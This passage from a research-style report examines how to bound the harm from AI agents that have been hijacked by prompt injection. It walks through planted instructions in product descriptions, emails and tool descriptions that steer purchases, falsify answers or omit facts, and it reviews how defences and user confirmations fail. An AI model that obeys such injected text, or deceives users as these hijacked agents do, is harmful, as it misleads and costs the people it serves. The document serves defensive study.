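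Sometimes the planner needs to know something about the hidden text. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting.

1. The agent fetches the emails, and the software hides their contents in a variable.
2. A quarantined model reads them and answers true or false: is there a meeting request?
3. The planner sees only that answer.
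4. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner creates the event from that variable without reading it.

The true-or-false answer is still untrusted, so the policy has to make an exception for it. Costa and colleagues justify the exception by including the type of data in the label. A true-or-false value limits the untrusted influence to one bit, while free text can carry an unlimited amount. This makes it very hard to smuggle in an instruction, but it doesn't limit harm, because one bit is enough to hide a payment request or to open the security gate in the GitHub triage example. The attacker can also choose the event's details in step 4.

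In tests on AgentDojo, the researchers counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. The benchmark's own scoring gave three successes against FIDES. The researchers inspected the recorded successes by hand and excluded several types, including "text-to-text" attacks, which change what the agent writes without changing its plan or leaking secrets. Excluding them is sensible when testing a policy on tool calls, but they are the attacks that matter for false answers, so a safety case can't use the count of zero as evidence about them.

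### Treating the user's screen as a destination

FIDES doesn't check answers to the user, because Costa and colleagues treat them as inconsequential. They add that designers can check answers where this assumption is wrong. The change would be small because every final answer already has a label, which the software could compare with a policy for the user's screen, just as it checks a payment.

The policy is harder to choose. A policy that allows only trusted data on the screen blocks false summaries of injected emails, but it also blocks accurate summaries of any email from a stranger. In AgentDojo, 90% of the travel tasks and 47.5% of the office tasks require a quarantined model to process what the tools return. This policy would block any of those tasks that use untrusted text and end with an answer to the user.

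Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, give the response channel a label. In their example, a public chat is labeled "untrusted", a company's internal chat is labeled "internal", and information may move from less sensitive levels to more sensitive ones but not the reverse. This keeps confidential files out of the public chat, but it also lets text from a stranger's web page into the internal chat. To block false answers, the designer needs a separate integrity label. Their proposal includes an optional rule that an answer may draw only on sources permitted to reach its channel. However, they don't claim to clean up free text, and they accept that an injection may still lead to unsafe suggestions.

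A more practical screen policy would set different rules for different types of data. It would allow dates, amounts, scores and true-or-false values even from untrusted text, since the designer can work out what a false one would do. It would allow free text only if the text came from a trusted source or had a visible label naming its source so the user could judge it.

Precise labels are difficult because a language model mixes everything it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls separating these flows an open research problem. If an assistant summarises nine emails from colleagues and one from a stranger, the cautious choice is to label the whole summary untrusted. Costa and colleagues also describe a finer label that lists everyone who could have written the data. It would show the user that the stranger might have influenced the summary, but not whether the stranger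 changed one word or all of it.

### What the labels cost

Information-flow control reduces the number of tasks an agent can finish on its own. The table gives completion rates on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
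| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables recovers more than half of the loss in office tasks, but only about a quarter in banking and just over a third in Slack. It makes the results worse in travel, because the policy already allows many of the tools that travel tasks need and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES's rate in travel rose from 41% to 68%. Some of the other failures are intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent.

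Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this comparison is unfair to information-flow control. Real agents often ask a person to approve consequential actions, so an ordinary agent that finishes more tasks may also interrupt its user more often. Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals each agent would need and how many tasks it could complete without any.

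With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without any approvals. Adding labels and asking only when a call broke the policy raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%. Prudentia, the study's own agent, receives the policies in advance and must justify opening a variable before doing so. It reached 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, against 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

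These figures count only approvals for tool calls. Answers to the user never need approval, so an agent could complete a task with no interruptions and still give a false summary. A strict screen policy would make every answer based on a stranger's text a violation that somebody has to approve, which would reduce the gains in autonomy.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But if the email also contains an injection, the user has endorsed that too, and the software will let the injection influence every later step. If the screen's policy relied on the same labels, the screen would accept any false answer that followed. Kolluri and colleagues leave to future work the design of approval prompts that attackers can't manipulate.

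Restrictive labels also tend to spread, which is called label creep. Once an agent has read restricted data, everything it writes carries the restriction, and so does every agent that receives its output. Gregory, Domico and colleagues measured label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), using a simulation without language models. They generated over 9,000 abstract tasks, assigned the tool calls to groups of agents connected in different ways, and counted the share of calls that introduced a restrictive label or ran under one.

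Labels spread least when agents could send results directly to the agents that needed them. With five agents and four sensitive calls in a 20-call task, passing everything through a central orchestrator raised the share of restricted calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Using more agents reduced the spread, as did giving all the sensitive tools to the same few agents. However, each direct link needs monitoring, and the number of links needed to connect every pair of agents grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20.

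No arrangement stopped the spread completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels. They simulated the spread of labels for sensitive data, but an "untrusted" label spreads by the same rule. The percentages depend on their invented tasks and on the assumption that agents never forget what they have read. An email assistant with long-term memory nearly fits that assumption. After it reads one stranger's email, a strict screen policy could block its later answers on unrelated subjects. Using a fresh model call for each source avoids this, because each call ends before its label can affect anything except its own output.

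### Which answers have a limit

A safety case can state a limit on how much one source can change an answer when ordinary code or an unaffected model controls the answer's form and each source controls only a known part of the answer.

| Answer | Limit that still applies after a hijack | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from *n* reviews on a 1–5 scale | *k* false scores move it by at most 4*k*/*n* | Separate calls, range checks, equal weights, evidence on the number of fake accounts |
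| Choice of the product with the highest average | Its honest score is at most 4*k*/*n* below the best | As above, with at least *n* reviews for every product |
| Ranking of CVs | *k* false scores push an honest candidate down by at most *k* places | One call per CV, with criteria set in advance |
| Field extracted from one email | The attacker can falsify the fields of their own emails only | One call per email, with the list assembled by code |
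| Free-text summary or advice | None, if the model writing it has read the attacker's text | – |

These limits are measured in score points, ranking places and extracted fields, so the safety case still has to work out how much harm a change within them could cause. A 0.4-point difference between headphones may hardly matter, while one false bank account number in an extracted field can cost the user thousands of euros. A product's average score also doesn't show whether the product suits this user or is worth its price.

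Free text has no limit of this kind, because there is no equivalent of a mean for sentences. A designer can sometimes replace free text with a count. For example, the assistant could report that 41 of 50 reviewers found the headphones comfortable, and each false review would change that count by at most one. This works for facts that many independent people can confirm, but not for the insurer's deadline, which appears in only one email, or for advice that depends on weighing many facts at once. If an assistant has to give such answers in its own words after reading untrusted text, the safety case should assume that the attacker can write the whole answer.

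## Whether the user's own checks catch the manipulation

When a design puts no limit on what an agent can write, a safety case often relies on the user, who confirms each purchase or can read the sources. That can reduce the harm, but a hijacked agent may control much of what the user has to go on. The user's check deserves credit only under three conditions:

1. The user sees facts that would expose the attack, and the agent neither chose nor worded them.
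2. The user knows enough to judge those facts.
3. The user has time to judge them.

Suppose the shopping assistant asks its user to confirm the €190 headphones. The product name and price come from the shop's checkout page, so the agent can't falsify them. But the agent wrote the explanation of why this pair is the best, and it left the €80 pair off the screen. A user who had asked for a particular model would spot the wrong product, but one who had asked for a decent pair for the train would have nothing to compare it with.

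Users can't always judge the information on their screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that people who aren't computer experts can't understand many of the commands an agent might ask them to confirm. The researchers expect a vigilant user of an email assistant to catch a wrong recipient or altered text, but not stolen data hidden in invisible characters. They also expect checking to be much harder by voice than on a desktop.

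### How much the facts on the screen matter

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In the paper's main example, the user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file name looks ordinary.

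| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

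In this design, software outside the agent records the facts, so the screen doesn't depend on the agent's account. Most of the improvement came from adding those facts. Rearranging them may have helped too, but the difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two screens.

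Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although the study assumed that everything on the screen was correct. In a separate test, the monitoring software flagged only 107 of 120 violations. The experiment therefore does not support a safety case that treats confirmation as a complete barrier. The study was small and exploratory, so its rates are only a rough guide.

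### What a signed payment mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets rules for purchases that agents make on a user's behalf. The user approves and digitally signs records called mandates. An Intent Mandate states what the user wants to buy; a Cart Mandate lists the item, price and shipping; and a Payment Mandate authorises the payment. The merchant checks the mandates before completing the sale.

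A digital signature is a code computed from a record and a secret key. If anyone changes the record, the code no longer matches. A valid signature on a cart proves that someone with the user's key approved that item at that price, and that nobody altered the cart afterwards. This stops a merchant from raising the price after approval, but it doesn't prove that the agent described the item truthfully or that the user saw the better alternatives.

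In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested whether a seller could exploit this gap. They built a shopping system from four agents, all running Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older Google model. One agent dealt with the user, and the others supplied products, managed credentials and processed payments. They used the version of the protocol in which the user is present to approve each mandate. Every trial began with the same request for outdoor basketball shoes.

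The attacker was a seller who could edit a product description but had no access to signatures, credentials or payment systems. The seller hid an instruction in the description, such as one telling the agent to always rank this product first. In ten trials without the injection, the agent never put an irrelevant product first. In ten trials with it, the agent put the seller's product first every time, and all the mandates remained valid. In six of those ten, the ranking clearly contradicted what the user wanted, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product partly fitted the request, so the injection's influence is harder to establish.

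The other ten of the 30 trials tested a different attack, in which a malicious user asked for another customer's stored data and obtained it twice. Permission bounds should prevent this access control failure.

Ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 69%, and the test covered only one model and one shopping request. Debi and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the product ranked first, and they report no human participants. Some people would have noticed the wrong brand and refused to sign. The results show that a valid signature can follow a manipulated choice, but they don't measure how often users would approve one.

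A safety case can therefore include a signed cart as a way to prevent later changes and to let users reject a product they would recognise as wrong. The signature can't be relied on to prevent the €190 purchase, because the headphones would look suitable to the user signing for them.

The Intent Mandate could protect the user better if it contained specific limits, such as wireless headphones under €100, and ordinary software compared the cart with them. The agent drafts this mandate, but in the tested system it does so before receiving any product descriptions, so text planted in a description comes too late to loosen the limits. An assistant that has already read its user's inbox lacks this safeguard, because an email could have hijacked it before it drafted the mandate.

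### Citations and missing facts

Citations let users compare an answer with its source. If the assistant claims that the insurer has renewed the policy and links to an email, the user can open the email and may see that a stranger sent it. This check can count in a safety case only if ordinary code creates the link and shows the sender's real address. Otherwise, the attacker can have the assistant link to a page that repeats the false claim.

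Citations let the user check what an answer contains, but not what the agent left out. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the general point that selective disclosure can change a decision even when every disclosed fact is true. If the assistant accurately summarises three emails and omits the insurer's payment request, all three citations will still be correct. The API gateway recommendation in the tests by Wang and colleagues would also have passed this check, because the agent's argument for the seller's product was true.

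To find the missing email, the user would have to read the whole inbox, which is the job they gave the assistant. A better check is to have ordinary code list the sender and subject of every email the summary doesn't mention. The user might then see the insurer's name and open the email. This works less well for web research, because a hijacked agent can also choose which pages to open, and the list can't include pages the agent never found.

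Both checks depend on users opening the links or reading the list. A safety case that credits these checks needs data on how often users do so, since displaying the links and the list doesn't show that anyone uses them.

### A second model that checks the purchase

Another option is to have a separate model decide whether a purchase is justified. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested this in *Preference Is Not Permission* on decisions by 16 models acting as shopping agents, using cases built from real shoppers' reviews. For example, a shopper's history might show that shoe fit matters to them, while the information about a pair of shoes either doesn't mention fit or includes reviews that disagree about it. Buying the shoes without asking the shopper would be a gamble.

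The checking model received only the shopper's concern and the product information. It decided whether the information showed that the product met the concern. If not, the system replaced the purchase with a request for the user to confirm it.

The results below are for the most permissive instruction, which told the agent to buy the best match without checking with the user.

| Measure | Result |
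|---|---|
| Purchases despite weak evidence, without the check | 36% of cases |
| Purchases despite weak evidence, with the check | 0% of cases |
| Requests for confirmation, with the check | 181 |
| Requests for confirmation, if the agent always asked | 657 |

The check triggered an unnecessary confirmation request for only 2% of purchases with good evidence. Using a separate model was important because the agents' own assessments would have caught only 60% of the purchases based on weak evidence.

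The check works well on careless agents, but the study included no attacker. Shimizu and colleagues wrote the product information and applied the check afterwards to recorded decisions. The checker agreed with their labels in 96% of cases, partly because they had deliberately made the evidence strong or weak. On a real shopping site, a seller could falsely claim that the shoes fit well, or plant an instruction for the checker alongside the one for the agent. The checker should therefore be considered hijacked too, unless the design isolates the seller's text.

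The check could also pass the €190 headphones because they meet the user's stated needs, even though the €80 pair would suit the user better. When the check stops a purchase, it sends the decision back to the user. The 0% therefore means only that no purchase went ahead automatically on weak evidence. Users might still have approved the purchases that the check stopped.

### Notes that point out manipulative tactics

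In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether on-screen notes could help people resist manipulation during a conversation. They asked 488 US adults to seek advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. Each participant sent the chatbot at least seven messages.

Of these participants, 250 used an ordinary chat window and the other 238 used DISARM, an interface that identifies manipulative tactics. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it labelled manipulative replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

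Without the notes, participants' beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale. With the notes, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Participants who saw the notes were also less willing to act on the advice, by about half a standard deviation. Their ratings of the chatbot's ethics and intentions fell further, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. So people can distrust an agent and still plan to follow some of its advice. The experiment measured participants' stated plans, not what they did.

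The notes would be hard to reproduce with a hijacked agent, because the information came from the chatbot. Before each reply, the chatbot chose a tactic and a goal, and DISARM displayed its choice. A hijacked agent could report that it was using no tactic. Smith and colleagues also tried having a language model identify tactics from the conversation alone, but its agreement with human annotators was close to chance. The two annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

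Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether mistaken warnings would make people reject honest advice. The notes also target tactics such as flattery and false urgency. A plain false statement that the insurer has renewed the policy uses neither, so even a perfect detector of manipulative tactics could miss it.

A safety case can cite DISARM as evidence that accurate notes change beliefs. To claim the same benefit when the agent is hijacked, the safety case would also need a detector that works without the agent's cooperation.

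### Overreliance and approval fatigue

Research on careless approval predates AI agents. As Hossain and colleagues recount, Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate. Later studies of AI advice by Bansal and colleagues (2021) and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) indicate that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make the advice easier to check. This is a particular problem with a hijacked agent because the attacker writes the explanation.

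Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that this can reduce overreliance. A shopping assistant could, for example, ask the user to set a price and list the features they need before it recommends anything, so that the user has their own standard for judging the recommendation. These older studies are useful for designing a check, but they don't measure how often users detect a hijacked agent.

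In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied compromised agents by giving 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing the best job candidate, without telling them that it was a security test. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could spot AI risks. Technical experts were often more easily deceived because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Security warnings often increased trust in the agent, apparently because users took them as a sign of transparency. Li and colleagues conclude that a good warning interrupts the user and makes the facts quick to check.

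People also approve actions they never requested even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The approval prompts described each action without recommending it.

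About 40% of unrequested actions still went ahead when participants had to approve every action, and about 60% did when they could write rules in advance. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved the action when the agent asked. Some may have been happy with the extra actions, so these approvals weren't necessarily all mistakes. Still, a prompt that accurately describes an action doesn't ensure that the user compares that action with their original request.

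Frequent prompts make careful checking less likely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative. Some users turned approvals off to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on one line.

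A long record of approvals is poor evidence that users check what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust in the agent.

Experiments may also overestimate how well people check, because they include so many attacks. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were unsafe. On the web, roughly one purchase in 6,000 involves a page with injected text, so someone who confirms two purchases a week would meet such a page about once every 58 years. Targeted attacks could be far more common, but most users will still confirm many legitimate purchases before they see a manipulated one.

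### A test for reviewers

A reviewer can test a claimed check without running the agent, using the actual screen that the user will see.

1. Mark everything that the agent wrote or selected, including links, pictures and the list of options.
2. Replace it with whatever would serve the attacker best, and delete anything the attacker would want to hide.
3. Ask what the user would still notice in the time they would normally spend.

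For the shopping and email assistant, the results might look like this:

| Attack | What the attacker can't change | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant picks the wrong model of headphones | Product name and price from the shop | The wrong model, if the user asked for a particular one |
| The assistant picks the €190 pair over the €80 pair | Product name and price from the shop | Probably nothing, because the €80 pair isn't shown |
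| The assistant claims that the insurer has renewed the policy | Nothing, unless code shows the source email and its sender | A stranger's address, if code shows it |
| The assistant omits the insurer's payment request | Nothing, unless code lists the emails left out | The insurer's name, if code lists it |
| The assistant puts a false account number on a bill | Any number saved from an earlier payment | A mismatch, if code compares the two numbers |
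| The assistant writes a false message to John Doe | The user's own knowledge of their plans | The false statement, if the user reads the full message before it goes out |

A safety case should not count user confirmation as a safeguard if the user would notice nothing wrong, however many times the assistant asks. Where users could notice an attack, the safety case still needs evidence of how often they do. The test should use the real screen and people like the intended users, with attacks mixed into a much larger number of legitimate requests. It should also count how many legitimate requests people refuse, because a screen that makes users reject everything would appear to catch every attack.

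If an experiment measured uptake with the confirmation screen in place, the result already excludes users who noticed the attack and backed out, so the safety case shouldn't subtract them again.

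## Choosing how to count the harm

Two people can agree on every measurement of a hijacked agent and still state different limits on its harm, because they count different things. There are four main rules for what to count:

- Exclusion: the argument covers tool actions only and leaves out what the agent tells people.
- Expected loss: the argument estimates how often users will act on false answers and how much they will lose on average.
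- Worst case: the argument treats the user as one of the agent's tools, so the limit includes anything the user can be talked into.
- Separate claim: the argument limits tool actions, and a second claim covers the agent's answers with its own evidence.

The choice of counting rule can decide whether an agent passes. The blast radius of an assistant that only answers questions is zero under the exclusion rule but may be unbounded under the worst-case rule.

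### Leaving answers out

The best argument for excluding harm done through the agent's answers is that a narrow safety claim is more useful than a broad one that turns out to be false. Engineers can test whether software blocks a payment, but no software can reliably decide whether a sentence is true. Many published defences also exclude answers, so a safety case that relies on one of them must exclude them too.

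He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) state their exclusions in *AttriGuard*. Their defence checks each tool call by rerunning the agent on a version of the untrusted text in which any instructions have less influence. If the agent no longer makes the call, the software attributes the call to the attacker. No fixed attack succeeded in their tests, but attacks optimised against the defence succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5.

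They list two non-goals. One is "text-to-text" attacks, which need no tool, such as getting an agent to write a biased paper review. The other is any task where the user lets attacker-editable content fully determine the agent's action, such as "Complete the to-do list in this file."

The second exclusion is narrow. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to read a web page, then email Alice if the page is in English and Bob if it isn't. An attack that makes the agent email Carol is in scope, because the user never let the page's content determine whether to email her. An attack that only switches the email from Alice to Bob appears to be out of scope. A steered purchase should be in scope, since the user wanted the reviews only to inform the agent's choice. Exclusion therefore doesn't have to leave out every harm within the agent's permissions, and a safety case should list the ones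 it leaves out.

*APEX* (2026) draws the line elsewhere. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the defence turns the user's request into a contract that specifies the permitted actions and the information that may determine them. The paper then sorts attacks into three groups:

- The agent takes an action, or uses a value in it, that the user did not authorise.
- The action is authorised, but it draws on information that the task gave it no reason to use.
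- Both the action and its sources are authorised, but the result is still harmful.

In the example of the third group, a user asks for a reply to an email based on its thread, and the attacker controls only the content of the reply. *APEX* puts this case outside its threat model, on the grounds that the gap lies in the user's own authorisation and needs a task-specific safety policy. Its attack success rates, 0% on five benchmarks and 0.56% on a sixth, are therefore not evidence about attacks that alter the text of authorised messages.

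A more detailed count of tool actions doesn't solve the problem. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent's risk by quantities that build up during a task. Some limits come from the user's request, such as $200 per transfer or three emails in total. Others come from past runs of similar tasks. The software records how many tool calls those runs made, how many of the calls changed data or contacted someone, and how many tokens the agent used, then sets each limit at the 95th percentile.

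The software blocks any call that breaks one of the user's limits. If a call would exceed a threshold based on past runs, the software prompts the agent to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. On DTap, the simulated services described earlier, these measures cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5% without reducing task completion.

None of these quantities measures what a user could lose from a false answer. In one DTap task, the user asked for the total owed on an internet bill. The agent looked up the right customer and received the right amount, $75.89, but told the user $80.00 because the attacker had hidden a false rounding rule in a tool's description. Du and colleagues explain that their software checks tool calls and does not verify free-form answers. They treat tool descriptions as trusted, and restoring the original descriptions cut the success of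 their strongest attacks to 1.2%. But a planted email could produce the same false total, with no extra tool calls for the software to count.

The main objection to exclusion is that the excluded harm still happens. An attacker who can't make the agent send money can make it give a false account number instead. A reader who sees "at most €200" will also assume the figure covers all harm. The exclusion should therefore appear in the same sentence as the limit: "at most €200 through tool actions, with false answers not assessed".

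### Multiplying out an expected loss

Under the expected-loss rule, the writer estimates the loss from each type of false answer as

*E* = *N* × *f* × *u* × *L*

where:

- *N* is the number of exposed tasks, in which the agent reads the attacker's text.
- *f* is the chance that the output format, and any check outside the attacker's control, lets the false answer through.
- *u* is uptake.
- *L* is the average loss when a user acts on the answer.

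The formula has no term for the chance that an injection succeeds, because an assume-compromise argument sets it to 1. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) notes that there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability of software failure. It similarly suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the risk from other factors.

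*N* still depends on how often attackers reach the agent, so a low exposure rate can make a dangerous agent look safe. Reporting the loss per hijacked task, *f* × *u* × *L*, alongside the loss per year helps because the per-task figure doesn't depend on the exposure rate. The yearly figure should come with the date and source of the rate it uses.

Once we assume the agent is hijacked, *f* is usually either 0 or 1, because the attacker will send the false answer if the format allows it. A value in between makes sense only when something outside the attacker's control varies, such as an independent monitor that catches only some false answers.

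Expected loss lets a designer compare two versions of an agent, or weigh the harm against the agent's benefits. It also keeps a trivial harm from counting as much as a serious one. The main objection is that the inputs are weak and the attacker can change them. Uptake figures come from low-stakes experiments, and exposure can rise overnight if someone posts an injection on a popular page.

An average also hides how losses are spread over time and across people. If 10,000 users ask about the same poisoned page on one day, a year's expected loss occurs that day. Taking €10,000 from one person causes the same total loss as taking €1 from each of 10,000 people, but it is much worse for the person affected. GPS World argues for keeping the probability of a risk separate from its severity and from people's aversion to it, so that different systems can be compared on the same basis. A safety case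 can do this by reporting uptake and loss as well as their product.

### Why the attacker's choice calls for a maximum

Averaging over accidental errors makes sense because they happen at some rate, but an attacker chooses which false answer to give. The table uses invented figures for a hijacked travel assistant whose replies can contain any text, so *f* is 1 throughout.

| False answer | Uptake | Loss if the user acts | Expected loss per hijacked task |
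|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a more expensive hotel | 30% | €40 | €12 |
| Leaves out a baggage fee | 60% | €50 | €30 |
| Asks for a fake visa payment | 5% | €1,000 | €50 |
| Gives the wrong departure time | 80% | €300 | €240 |

The average of the four is €83, but an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible will have the assistant give the wrong departure time, so the figure to use is €240. The average can also depend on which attacks the tester runs. If 97 of 100 test attacks promote hotels and the other three each try one of the remaining answers, the average for the same assistant falls to about €15.

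Each false statement's uptake should be multiplied by its loss before the statements are compared. Multiplying the highest uptake in the table by the highest loss gives €800, which overstates the harm because few users would make the fake payment. If a single reply can contain several false statements, the maximum also has to cover combinations of them. All four together could cost the user up to €332, assuming that one lie doesn't make the others less believable.

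The wrong departure time belongs in the table even if few attackers would choose to cause it. It's reasonable to expect attackers to prefer making money to causing the largest possible loss, since the hotel earns a commission and a missed flight usually benefits nobody. Promotion is a documented motive for planting text on real websites. But a rival airline or a vandal has different motives, and the published cases reveal little about attackers who haven't been caught. Motive is a good reason to lower the estimate of how many tasks a type of attacker will reach.

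### Treating the user as a tool

The worst-case rule applies the definition of blast radius literally, so it covers every text the agent could write as well as every tool call it is permitted to make. It assumes that readers will do whatever the attacker wants, as far as they are able. The limit on harm therefore covers the user's permissions as well as the agent's.

The main advantage of this rule is that it needs no uptake experiments. It is also less extreme than it sounds, because nearly everyone might act on a false statement that a bill has been paid.

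The harm has a finite limit when something outside the agent restricts either its answer or what the user can do with that answer. An agent that can only choose among three approved funds, on a platform that accepts at most €1,000, can't cost the user more than €1,000 through that choice. If the agent can also write freely, the user could lose more, because the agent could tell them to invest somewhere else.

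There may be no finite limit on the harm an open-ended adviser can cause. It could persuade someone to sell a house, stop taking a medicine or accuse a colleague of theft. The user's financial losses can't exceed what they own or can borrow, but that limit is too high to be useful, and there is no agreed way to put a figure on a death. Some victims would also be people who never used the agent.

The main objection is that the rule applies too broadly. An email program also shows its user text from strangers, and a phone lets a caller talk someone into a bad investment. If every such system fails, the rule can't help anyone choose between them. The rule also doesn't account for how often people refuse. In the human experiments on uptake, many participants rejected the option that a manipulative assistant promoted.

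The rule still helps identify outputs that need a tighter format. If a free-text reply has no finite limit, the designer can ask whether a date, an amount or a choice from a list would do instead. A cap set by someone else, such as a bank's daily transfer limit, can also count, provided the safety case shows that it applies to the intended users and that they can't lift it on the agent's advice.

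### Making a separate claim about answers

Under the fourth rule, the safety case contains separate claims about tool actions and answers. The claim about answers might be that the assistant states a wrong amount or deadline without warning in fewer than one in 1,000 answers to users' questions about bills.

Separating the claim about permission bounds from the claim about answers keeps strong evidence for the first from making the second look better supported than it is. It also clarifies which evidence supports the second claim. Reading each email in a separate model call limits false answers even after a hijack. A low rate of successful injections is evidence only that a hijack is unlikely, so a claim based on it is no longer an assume-compromise argument.

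If the claims are separate, readers may remember only the strong one, and some harms may not clearly belong to either. For example, if a hijacked agent persuades its user to approve a forbidden payment, the team responsible for tool actions may see a valid approval, while the team responsible for answers may consider it a payment problem. The safety case has to assign approvals to one of the claims.

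### The precedent in satellite navigation

Aviation already treats wrong information as a hazard in itself. *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* explains that GPS was not designed for safety-critical use and can occasionally mislead users, so engineers planned a network of ground stations to warn them about faulty signals. SatSleuth's *Primary Civil Aviation Concerns with GPS* says the main purpose of such warnings is to detect failures that would otherwise show a pilot "hazardously misleading" navigation information.

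*The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) describes two limits used in the international standard. The alert limit is the largest position error that an operation can tolerate. The receiver keeps recalculating the protection level, which is an upper bound on the error. Information is misleading if the real error exceeds the protection level. It is hazardously misleading if the real error exceeds the alert limit and the pilot gets no timely warning.

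For the most demanding approaches the system supports, called Category I, the vertical alert limit is 10 to 15 metres and the warning must arrive within six seconds. A less demanding type of approach allows 50 metres and ten seconds. For both, the chance of an unsafe error without a warning must stay below 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one in five million. The formal limit is slightly stricter because it applies to misleading information in general, not only the hazardous kind.

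The vertical protection level is 5.33 times the estimated standard deviation of the vertical error. If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that an error exceeds this level is 10⁻⁷. With a standard deviation of 2 metres, the protection level is about 10.7 metres. This is acceptable if the alert limit is 15 metres, but if the limit is 10 metres, the receiver must flag the system as unavailable for the approach.

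A safety case for an agent can take the same form as this claim. It can set a tolerance for each use, count only errors that reach the user without a warning, and allow the agent to give no answer. An assistant that says it can't confirm a deadline is less useful, but it doesn't mislead the user.

The analogy is much weaker as a source of numbers. The factor of 5.33 assumes a particular distribution of random errors, and Roturier and colleagues note that even ordinary errors may not fit it. The errors an attacker causes don't follow a distribution. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* warns that forged correction messages can cause "large, unbounded errors", so an attack on those messages can make the calculation fail in navigation too.

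ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, also defines its signal requirements for a receiver with no faults. In an assume-compromise argument, the agent takes the place of the receiver and is assumed to have failed, so the warning would have to come from something the attacker doesn't control.

Position errors are also easy to measure in metres, but there is no equivalent unit for a summary that leaves out a deadline. Testing alone can't show that an agent meets aviation's standard of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Aviation's standard would take about 15 million, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

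### Grading answers by how people use them

Medical regulators face a similar problem with software that harms patients only through decisions people base on it. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) grades such software from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), based on how serious the patient's situation is and what the software's information is used for.

| What the information is for | Grade in a critical situation | Grade in a serious situation | Grade in a non-serious situation |
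|---|---|---|---|
| Treating or diagnosing the patient now | IV | III | II |
| Guiding the next test or treatment | III | II | I |
| Informing only, with no action expected soon | II | I | I |

Software that analyses brain images to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in category IV, while software that stores old blood pressure readings for a doctor to review is in category I.

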